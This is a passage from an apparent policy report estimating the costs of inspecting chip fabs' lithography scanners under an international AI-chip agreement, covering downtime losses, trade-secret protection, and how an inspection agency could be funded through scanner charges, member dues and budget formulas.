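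| Class | Exposures an hour | Exposures per wafer on this class | Assumed price of a wafer | Lost sales per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 150 | 20 | €15,000 | about €110,000 |
| Immersion DUV | 250 | 48 | €8,000 | about €42,000 |
| Legacy | 80 | 30 | €1,500 | €4,000 |

The loss is larger for faster machines. ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2025* (2025) gives a speed of 220 wafers an hour for the latest standard EUV model, which would raise the loss to €165,000. Tom's Hardware gives 330 an hour for the best immersion machines, which would make the loss €55,000. But the table's figures are more likely too high than too low, because they average about €14,300 an hour over the world's scanners, nearly twice the industry's actual sales per scanner-hour.

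The EUV estimate has some outside support. *Physics based modelling of the impact of Unicom settings*, a thesis in Delft University of Technology's repository, estimates that unscheduled stoppages cost customers around $38 million a year per EUV machine. At €110,000 an hour, that would be about 300 hours of stoppages a year, or 3.5 percent of the time, which is plausible.

A short stop may delay sales without losing them. Neefs and colleagues report that a chipmaker can need up to 27 days to recover from 24 hours of downtime, because the rest of the fab waits for its scanners. That implies spare capacity of about 4 percent. At the same rate, a fab would need four or five days to make up for a four-hour check. A fab with full order books and no spare capacity could not make up the lost output.

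The next table multiplies the hourly costs by four hours per full check.

| Cost of a stopped hour | Baseline, 10,000 checks a year | Sampled and graded, 1,782 checks a year |
|---|---|---|
| By class, as above | €574 million | €270 million |
| €72,000 for every scanner | €2.9 billion | €513 million |
| €120,000 for every scanner | €4.8 billion | €855 million |
| The agency's own cost | €600–720 million | €170–200 million |

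Even by the lowest estimates, stopping machines for the sampled checks would cost the fabs more than the inspections would cost the agency. More than half of the €270 million would come from the 330 EUV scanners.

### Inspecting during maintenance

Scanners already stop for many hours a year. *Inside ASML*, from the investors' blog thedutchinvestors, reports that DUV machines work more than 95 percent of the time and EUV machines 80 to 85 percent, though the blog is a weak source. At those rates, an EUV scanner is idle for at least 1,300 hours a year and a DUV scanner for up to 440. A four-hour check would fit easily into the idle time of either machine, and ASML already plans maintenance around its customers' production schedules.

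Inspectors would also see more during maintenance, when the covers are off. Engineers normally run test wafers before returning a machine to production, so an inspector could watch those instead of asking for a separate test. Inspecting during maintenance matters most for EUV scanners, which work in a vacuum and take a long time to open. In 2019, AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* reported that a new modular design should cut the time to replace a faulty mirror from 48 hours to 8–10 hours.

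Inspectors would still slow the engineers down. If each check lengthened the stop by half an hour, the lost time under the sampled regime would cost the fabs about €34 million a year instead of €270 million. Escorts and wafers bring the total to the €56 million given above.

Long breakdowns cost ASML's customers far more than inspections would. According to *Increasing Chip Availability Through a New After-Sales Service Supply Concept at ASML* (2022), a 20 percent cut in the number of extremely long stoppages was worth an estimated €1.5 billion a year to the industry. If the benefit was proportional to the number of stoppages avoided, the remaining 80 percent cost about €6 billion a year.

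Inspecting during planned maintenance has two drawbacks for an agency. First, the fab chooses the date. Inspectors could still check a machine's identity, which is hard to fake for a day, but they would need surprise visits to check how the fab uses it. Second, the time available will shrink as machines become more reliable. Bits&Chips' *ASML expects High-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end* gives ASML's availability target for its newest scanners as 90 percent, and later 93 percent, which would reduce downtime from 876 hours a year to 613.

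### What an inspector could learn

A competitor who knows how many scanners of each model a fab has can estimate how many wafers it can make. If the inspector also counts the nearby etching machines, their ratio to scanners suggests how often the fab repeats exposures to print fine lines. The floor layout is less sensitive, though it shows how the company moves wafers between steps.

The scanner's settings, or recipes, are worth much more, and a company may spend years refining them. They include the dose of light for each layer and the corrections that keep one exposure lined up with the last. Exposure logs can reveal these settings, along with the size of a customer's chip and the number of wafers it has ordered. Someone who saw a listed company's logs a month before it published its results could use them to trade its shares. The logs are the agency's best evidence of how a fab uses its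 scanners, but they are also the records the fab most wants to protect.

A recent case at TSMC shows how valuable such information can be to a supplier. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese chip equipment maker. According to the indictment, as reported by Taipei Times (2026), he repeatedly asked two TSMC engineers for trade secrets between mid-2023 and the first half of 2025. Prosecutors said Tokyo Electron used the material to improve its etching machines and win a contract for TSMC's 2-nanometre process. TSMC noticed irregularities itself and filed a complaint in July 2025.

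In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen to 10 years in prison (Lai and Chan 2026, *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*). It also sentenced four other people and fined Tokyo Electron NT$150 million ($4.8 million), though Taiwan News reported that the court suspended the fine for three years. Tokyo Electron said that neither the court nor the company's own investigation had found that it was involved as an organisation.

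In July 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former TSMC deputy manager with trying to leak core technologies to China, and asked for a seven-year sentence (Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (2026)). James reported in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (2026) that the former manager allegedly copied 21 confidential documents, and that the case grew out of an investigation into a suspected spy network linked to the Chinese military. No court has yet tested these accusations.

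In both cases the information came from documents, through people the company had trusted with them, and not from a visitor looking around a cleanroom. An inspector who reads serial numbers from the aisle is a smaller risk than one who can search the fab's records. The Tokyo Electron case also shows a risk in relying on makers' engineers, because suppliers have a commercial use for what they learn. Information can also get out without criminal intent. The ASML article about the fibres at TSMC is marked "Confidential" but is on a writer's public portfolio.

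A leak could do more damage to an agreement on AI chips than lost sales. If stolen recipes raised the share of Huawei's chips that work from 20 to 30 percent, the wafers for its 2026 target would yield another 800,000 working chips, 80 times Baker's threshold for a serious violation.

### How inspectorates protect secrets

Enrichment plants have the most developed rules for protecting proprietary information during inspections. The IAEA sorts activities in a centrifuge hall into those inspectors carry out, those they may watch and those the operator should hide. It suggests agreed routes that keep proprietary equipment out of sight but still let inspectors see the pipes. It allows curtains or covers only where limiting access would not be enough. In a fab, the route could follow the aisles, with each scanner's serial number on the side facing the aisle. Negotiating routes could take two inspectors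 two days per site, a one-time total of 1,200 person-days for 300 sites.

If two inspectors wait an hour on each visit while staff blank the screens and cover the settings, the 1,400 visits a year would take another 350 person-days. This wait and the time for cleanroom clothing would together raise the sampled total by up to 19 percent. The hour would also give a cheating fab time to take a forbidden wafer off a scanner, so the agency would need to secure the scanner's log before the covering begins.

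Chemical-weapons rules allow even longer delays. In a challenge inspection, the host may wait up to 108 hours (four and a half days) after inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the area they asked to see. It can also remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. Governments accepted this delay because the alternative was no access to military sites. Two hours would be a better limit for a chip fab.

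A fab could also keep its data on site, but the agency's analysts would then have to visit to read the logs instead of working from an office. Reading the logs takes about 890 person-days a year in the sampled regime.

The IAEA's model agreement lets a state draw a boundary around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors measure only what goes in and comes out. This would work poorly for lithography, because a count of wafers in and out does not show what the fab printed on them.

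Governments can refuse particular inspectors, and they sometimes use this right to weaken an inspectorate. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several IAEA inspectors, who according to Grossi made up about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors there. A compute agency would be more vulnerable to this, because it would have few process engineers and most would come from a handful of countries. The treaty could cap refusals at, say, one in ten nominees a year.

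Binding inspectors to secrecy takes no inspection time, but it gives a fab little compensation if a secret leaks. OPCW inspectors sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave, long enough for most chip recipes to lose much of their value. The director-general can lift the immunity of someone who seriously breaks the rules, but the organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff. A company that lost a recipe worth hundreds of millions of euros could at best sue one former inspector, who could never pay that much. Chipmakers would probably insist on a compensation fund and a way to prove where a leak began, such as a record of every file an inspector opened.

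### When rivals inspect each other

Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the openness that proves a state's compliance may also make the state less secure. This trade-off would be sharpest for the United States and China. Outsiders can only guess how many immersion scanners China has. A register would give an exact list, which American officials could use to decide which spare parts to block. Chinese engineers would like to know how TSMC and Intel run their EUV scanners.

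Using international staff would not fully guard against spying. In January 1999 American newspapers reported, citing US officials, that American spies had worked undercover on the United Nations teams inspecting Iraq's weapons. China would assume that any agency with American inspectors also had spies, and many Americans would assume the same of Chinese inspectors. Sending only citizens of third countries would help, but the Netherlands and Japan have the most scanner engineers outside the United States and China, and both restrict exports of chip equipment to China.

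Despite this distrust, both governments could accept inspectors checking serial numbers and seals and walking an agreed route, if the numbers of visits were equal or followed a published rule. These checks reveal mainly what the register already contains. Access to exposure logs and half-finished wafers would be harder to agree on. Without it, inspectors could confirm that a fab owns the scanners it declares, but would have almost no chance of noticing that it had used them to print AI chips.

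Harack and colleagues propose a similar solution for AI work: a data centre that both sides have inspected, which runs calculations without revealing the underlying data. Each advanced fab could have a small version, a computer that would read the complete log and report only the number of exposures, whether they match the declared output and whether anyone has altered the record. At an assumed €200,000 each, computers for 100 sites would cost €20 million. Both governments would need to examine the hardware and software, then keep the machine under joint seals.

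Wafers are harder to check, because a sample that leaves the site can be cut up and studied. Inspectors could instead examine wafers in the fab with a microscope, at a magnification high enough to tell an AI chip's large repeated blocks from a phone processor but too low to show the fine structure. Nobody appears to have tested whether this works on a wafer with only a few finished layers. A trial would need a willing chipmaker and some wafers whose contents the inspectors did not know.

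## Who should pay for a compute agency?

A compute agency should raise most of its money from a yearly charge on each scanner, paid by the fab that owns it, and the rest from member states' dues. If the charge covered the agency's whole budget, it would average €20,000 per scanner at €200 million a year, the upper estimate for the sampled and graded regime. Fabs could easily afford that, but it would be harder to keep the money coming during a political dispute.

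### Dues from states

The UN General Assembly sets a scale of dues that reflects each member's capacity to pay, and many other international bodies copy it. The chemical weapons treaty requires the OPCW to use the UN scale, adjusted for differences in membership. The OPCW (2024) budgeted €87.6 million for 2025, of which dues were to supply €80.0 million.

The IAEA starts from the UN scale but charges for safeguards separately. Its *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) sets out the method for 2026. The United States, the largest payer, has a base rate of 25 percent, compared with 22 percent at the UN. The 21 members with the lowest rate pay 0.001 percent each, and the remaining members pay about 96 percent of their UN rates.

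Safeguards cost €172.4 million of the €439 million total. The IAEA gave 122 "shielded" members partial relief from their share, which it has been phasing out since 2006 over periods of 7 to 25 years. Only the last group still gets relief, and pays 88 percent of its base rate. A member of that group with a base rate of 0.1 percent owes about €152,000 for safeguards instead of €172,000. Thirty-two "unshielded" members make up the difference.

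On the IAEA's scale, a €200 million compute agency would charge the United States at least €50 million a year and each of the lowest-rated members about €2,000. The United States and China together would owe about €90 million, or €315 million if the agency ran the baseline regime at €700 million. Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, would owe nothing because it is not a UN member and is not on the scale.

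The chemical weapons treaty also normally requires a state that owns chemical weapons to pay for the inspectors who verify their destruction.

### Fees from operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, collects most of its budget from the companies it regulates. By law it must recover approximately all its costs, apart from listed exceptions such as fee relief for small companies and universities. The agency's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) lists a budget of $971.5 million and fees of $818.8 million, or 84 percent of the budget.

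Companies pay for licensing reviews and inspections by the hour, at $337. These bills bring in only $188.2 million. The commission recovers the other $630.6 million through annual fees, which it calculates separately for each class of licensee. For reactors, it takes the cost of overseeing the whole class, subtracts the expected hourly bills, makes some small adjustments and divides the rest equally:

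$527.6 million ÷ 95 reactors = $5.55 million per reactor

An enrichment plant pays $2.54 million a year, or about €2.2 million at an assumed $1.15 to the euro. This happens to fall within the estimated €2.0–2.4 million that the IAEA spends to inspect a large plant.

Hourly fees alone could not fund a compute agency. At the American rate of $337 an hour, an eight-hour day costs about €2,300, a tenth of the IAEA's full cost per person-day. The American rate is lower because it spreads overheads over 1,481 working hours per employee, including desk time, while an IAEA inspector spends only 25 to 40 days a year on site. If fabs paid the American rate for the 8,273 person-days in the sampled and graded regime, the agency would collect about €19 million and would need an annual fee to cover the other 90 percent of its costs.

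With equal shares, each operator's bill also depends on how many others are paying. The Palisades plant in Michigan rejoined the operating reactors in 2025, and without it the other 94 would each have paid about $59,000 more. A fab closure would likewise raise the remaining fabs' bills.

### A levy on a product

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) pay for damage from tanker spills. Any company or public body that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a year must contribute. IOPC Funds (2025) describes how the levy works. Governments report who received how much oil, an assembly of member states decides the total, and the organisation divides it by the tonnage:

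£8 million ÷ 1,445 million tonnes = £0.0055 per tonne

A company that received 10 million tonnes would owe about £55,000 to the general fund, plus a share of any levy for a large spill. It gets the invoice directly, and its government owes nothing unless it has volunteered to pay.

The system collects its money well. IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records payment of 98 percent of contributions. Reporting is weaker. At the end of 2025, 30 of the 123 member states had overdue oil reports, and the Dominican Republic's dated back to 1999. Since 2023 the director has been able to send invoices based on estimates. If a state's reports or its companies' payments are two years late, the organisation delays compensation to that state's public authorities. Sixteen states were in that position.

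The organisation has not had to collect from the United States, which is only an observer, or from mainland China, because China applies the convention only in Hong Kong. These two countries would matter most to a compute agency.

### What scanners, wafers and AI chips would pay

The table divides the cost of two inspection regimes by six quantities on which a fee could be based. The number of AI chips and the total number of wafers are assumptions. The number of wafers with EUV layers is an estimate for the world's 330 EUV scanners, assuming 20 exposures per wafer.

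| Charge on | Number a year | Sampled and graded, €200 million | Baseline, €700 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scanner in a fab | 10,000 | €20,000 | €70,000 |
| EUV and immersion scanners only | 2,130 | €94,000 | €329,000 |
| New scanners sold | 500 | €400,000 | €1.4 million |
| All wafers, as 300 mm equivalents | 120 million | €1.70 | €5.80 |
| Wafers with EUV layers | 18 million | €11 | €39 |
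| AI chips | 10 million | €20 | €70 |

*Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* gives ASML's 2025 sales as €32.7 billion, so the two totals equal 0.6 and 2.1 percent of sales. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips at about $500,000, or roughly €27,000 each. Even the baseline charge of €70 would add only 0.3 percent to that price.

A flat charge per scanner would take the largest share of sales from old fabs. The 19-scanner fab described earlier would pay €380,000 a year, or 0.07 percent of sales of €540 million. A campus with 100 scanners would pay €2 million, or 0.014 percent of sales of €14.4 billion.

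The American commission's method of charging each class for its own oversight would be fairer. Legacy scanners, and the fabs that have only legacy scanners, account for 24 percent of the work in the sampled and graded regime. The fee would then be about €6,100 for each legacy scanner and about €71,000 for each EUV or immersion scanner. The old fab's bill would fall to 0.02 percent of its sales. The campus would pay 0.03 percent of its sales if half of its scanners were EUV or immersion machines.

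A charge per scanner gives fabs only a small reason to hide machines, because €71,000 a year is little compared with the price of an EUV scanner. If a fab failed to declare its machines, the agency could bill it using the makers' shipping records, much as the oil fund bills from estimates.

### A chip slump and a growing fleet

A charge on sales would provide the least steady income. ASML's scanner sales fell by 27 percent between 2023 and 2025, while the number of scanners in fabs kept rising. A levy on new scanners would also miss upgrades. Dassen says customers upgraded so many EUV machines in 2025 that a substantial part of ASML's EUV revenue moved from system sales to its service and upgrade business. A levy of 0.6 percent on all ASML's sales would include upgrades, but it would raise between €264 million and €360 million in 2030, based on the company's sales forecast of €44–60 billion.

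The oil fund avoids this problem by setting the total it will collect before it sets the rate. If less oil arrives, the rate per tonne rises and the income stays the same. An agency could do this with any base in the table, but the rate would vary least if it were charged on scanners, because few fabs scrap them in a slump.

AI chips are the worst base for a permanent levy. If the agreement succeeded in halving their production, the charge on each remaining chip would have to double. A fab could also dispute whether a particular design counted as an AI chip.

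Dues do not depend on the chip market, but they grow with the number of scanners only if members vote for an increase.

### When a large payer refuses

If the United States and China both withheld their dues, the agency would lose 45 percent of its income. In The Korea Times, Tilemann and Carlson call the two countries' late payments to the IAEA "bullying behaviour" and add that Japan, South Korea and Australia pay in full and on time.

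A scanner charge would shift much of the cost to places with many fabs, including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China would pay about €40 million a year in dues, whereas a scanner charge would cost its fabs about €24 million if it has 340 immersion scanners, plus a smaller sum for legacy machines. The agency would gain more reliable payers, but Japan and South Korea might reasonably ask why their companies should pay for an agreement made mainly to reassure the United States and China.

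The oil fund had a similar problem when Japan received 31.6 percent of the oil counted for its supplementary fund, which offers extra compensation. A temporary rule limited Japanese companies to 20 percent of the levy and spread the difference among companies elsewhere. The rule lapsed in 2010, after the fund had grown. A compute agency could set the same limit on any one country's share.

Governments can still block payments when the agency invoices fabs directly. Iran has asked for leniency because sanctions prevent payments to the oil spill fund, according to Lloyd's List's *Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund*. An agreement on chips would need to explicitly exempt payments to the agency from sanctions and set a penalty for late payment that starts within months. The agency could charge interest, then ask scanner makers to withhold new scanners and upgrades until the fab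 had paid. It should not suspend inspections over unpaid bills, because a cheating fab might stop paying to avoid being inspected.

Scanner makers could also collect the charge for the agency. ASML could add it to service bills, so TSMC would pay without China having to accept Taiwan as a party to the treaty. But the arrangement would fail wherever export controls ended servicing, and it would give the Dutch government control over most of the agency's income.

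### Whether payers could influence inspectors

In the Indian audit experiment described earlier, auditors reported more honestly when the factories did not choose or pay them directly. The oil fund similarly separates payment from control. Companies pay, but an assembly of member states is responsible for the fund's finances, according to IOPC Funds' *1992 Fund Financial Review 2024* (2026). Congress likewise sets the American nuclear regulator's budget.

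Politicians can still use the fees to put pressure on a regulator. In May 2025 a presidential order called for fixed caps on what the commission charges for certain licensing reviews, partly to enforce deadlines. The caps do not apply to inspections, but a government that wanted faster, lighter checks on fabs could ask for similar caps on inspection fees. Hourly fees are especially open to this pressure because every extra hour of questions adds to the operator's bill, whereas a fixed annual charge does not change whether inspectors stay for one day or three.

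### Buyers and states without fabs

Fabs would probably pass most of the charge on to their customers, who would barely notice it. An old fab could not easily do this if it competed with one in a country outside the agreement. The oil fund counts oil that arrives in a non-member's port and then travels overland to a member. Members could likewise charge importers for chips from non-member fabs, though tracing cheap chips inside finished products might cost more than the charge would raise.

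States without fabs would prefer a scanner charge to dues. In 2024, 38 members of the oil fund received no contributing oil, so nobody in those countries owed its main fund anything for that year. All 38 still belong to the assembly that sets the levy, which the companies that pay it may resent. The supplementary fund is stricter. It treats every member as receiving at least a million tonnes of contributing oil, and the government pays the levy on any shortfall.

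A sensible split would be 80 percent from scanners and 20 percent from dues. Dues would come to €40 million, of which the United States and China would owe €18 million. Every member would have some stake in how the agency spent its money, and if both countries stopped paying dues, the agency would lose 9 percent of its income, compared with 45 percent if it were funded by dues alone.

### Rules for the budget

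The IAEA's flat budget shows what happens when members must vote for each increase. Suppose a compute agency started with €200 million, prices rose by 3.8 percent a year (the adjustment that IAEA members refused) and its work grew by 5 percent a year with the scanner fleet. After five years the agency would need €308 million, and a flat budget would pay for only 65 percent of the work.

A formula would make growth the default. The amounts below follow from the sampled and graded regime, at about €24,200 per person-day.

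| For each | Person-days a year | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| Site with EUV or immersion scanners | 48 | €1.16 million |
| Site with only legacy scanners | 4 | €97,000 |
| EUV scanner | 1.5 | €36,000 |
| Immersion scanner | 0.55 | €13,400 |
| Legacy scanner | 0.15 | €3,600 |

The formula should count sites as well as scanners. Adding 500 scanners at existing sites, including 60 EUV and 150 immersion machines, would increase the inspection work by about 2.6 percent. Opening 16 new advanced fabs on separate sites, each with 13 EUV, 12 immersion and 25 legacy scanners, would increase it by 15 percent. A budget based only on the number of scanners would be too large in the first case and far too small in the second.

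Automatic growth would weaken the pressure to save money, so members could subtract 1 percent a year for expected efficiencies and review the amounts every five years. A large majority of members should be able to change the budget, but the formula should apply if no such majority agrees on a change.

A compute agency's regular budget should pay for all inspections, with voluntary contributions kept for training and research. The IAEA depends on voluntary contributions for €187.6 million of its operating and investment needs in 2026, across all its programmes.

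The agency would also need a reserve. The oil fund's main body has raised its working capital to £19 million for 2026, more than three times its administrative budget, according to *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*. Part of that money is for compensation, so an inspectorate would need a smaller reserve relative to its budget. A reserve of six months' spending, or €100 million, would cover a year in which the United States and China paid no dues and fabs withheld half of the scanner charge. A 10 percent surcharge would raise that amount in five years. The agency would need a separate rule to stop members from using the reserve to lower their bills.

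The agency would have to spend money before the treaty took effect, when it had no legal power to charge anyone. If it hired a quarter of its staff two years ahead and half one year ahead, they would cost about €150 million. At the prices assumed earlier, cameras for the advanced scanners would add €53 million and computers for reading exposure logs €20 million. The total, roughly €220 million, is a little more than a year's running costs. States could lend the agency this money and recover it through the scanner charge over ten years, which would add 11 percent to the bill.

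This kind of preparation has been done before. Signatories of the chemical weapons treaty paid for a preparatory commission in The Hague for four years before the treaty took effect in 1997. The oil fund's staff are now building a reporting system for a 2010 convention on other hazardous cargoes, which their director expects to take effect in 2027. Lenders to a compute agency would have to accept that its treaty might also take many years to come into effect, or never do so.

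### Is money the obstacle?

Published proposals for an AI agency have focused on problems other than funding. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) examines how the IAEA and the OPCW dealt with Iran, Syria and Russia and concludes that enforcement depends on the major powers, but it does not discuss who would pay. Scher and colleagues see a lack of political will as the obstacle, and accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

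On that view, money would not prevent an agreement. Governments willing to halt the largest AI training runs would hardly abandon the plan over €200 million a year, or even €700 million. The sums support this, since either amount is small compared with the sales of one scanner maker.

The IAEA's experience suggests that the trouble would come later. Its members agree that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is vital, yet they have kept its budget flat. Wasil expects support for any agreement to rise and fall with changes of leadership, and funding is one of the easiest kinds of support to withdraw quietly. Negotiators would have the most influence over the budget rules before anyone signed, so they should write the charge, the formula and the reserve into the treaty.
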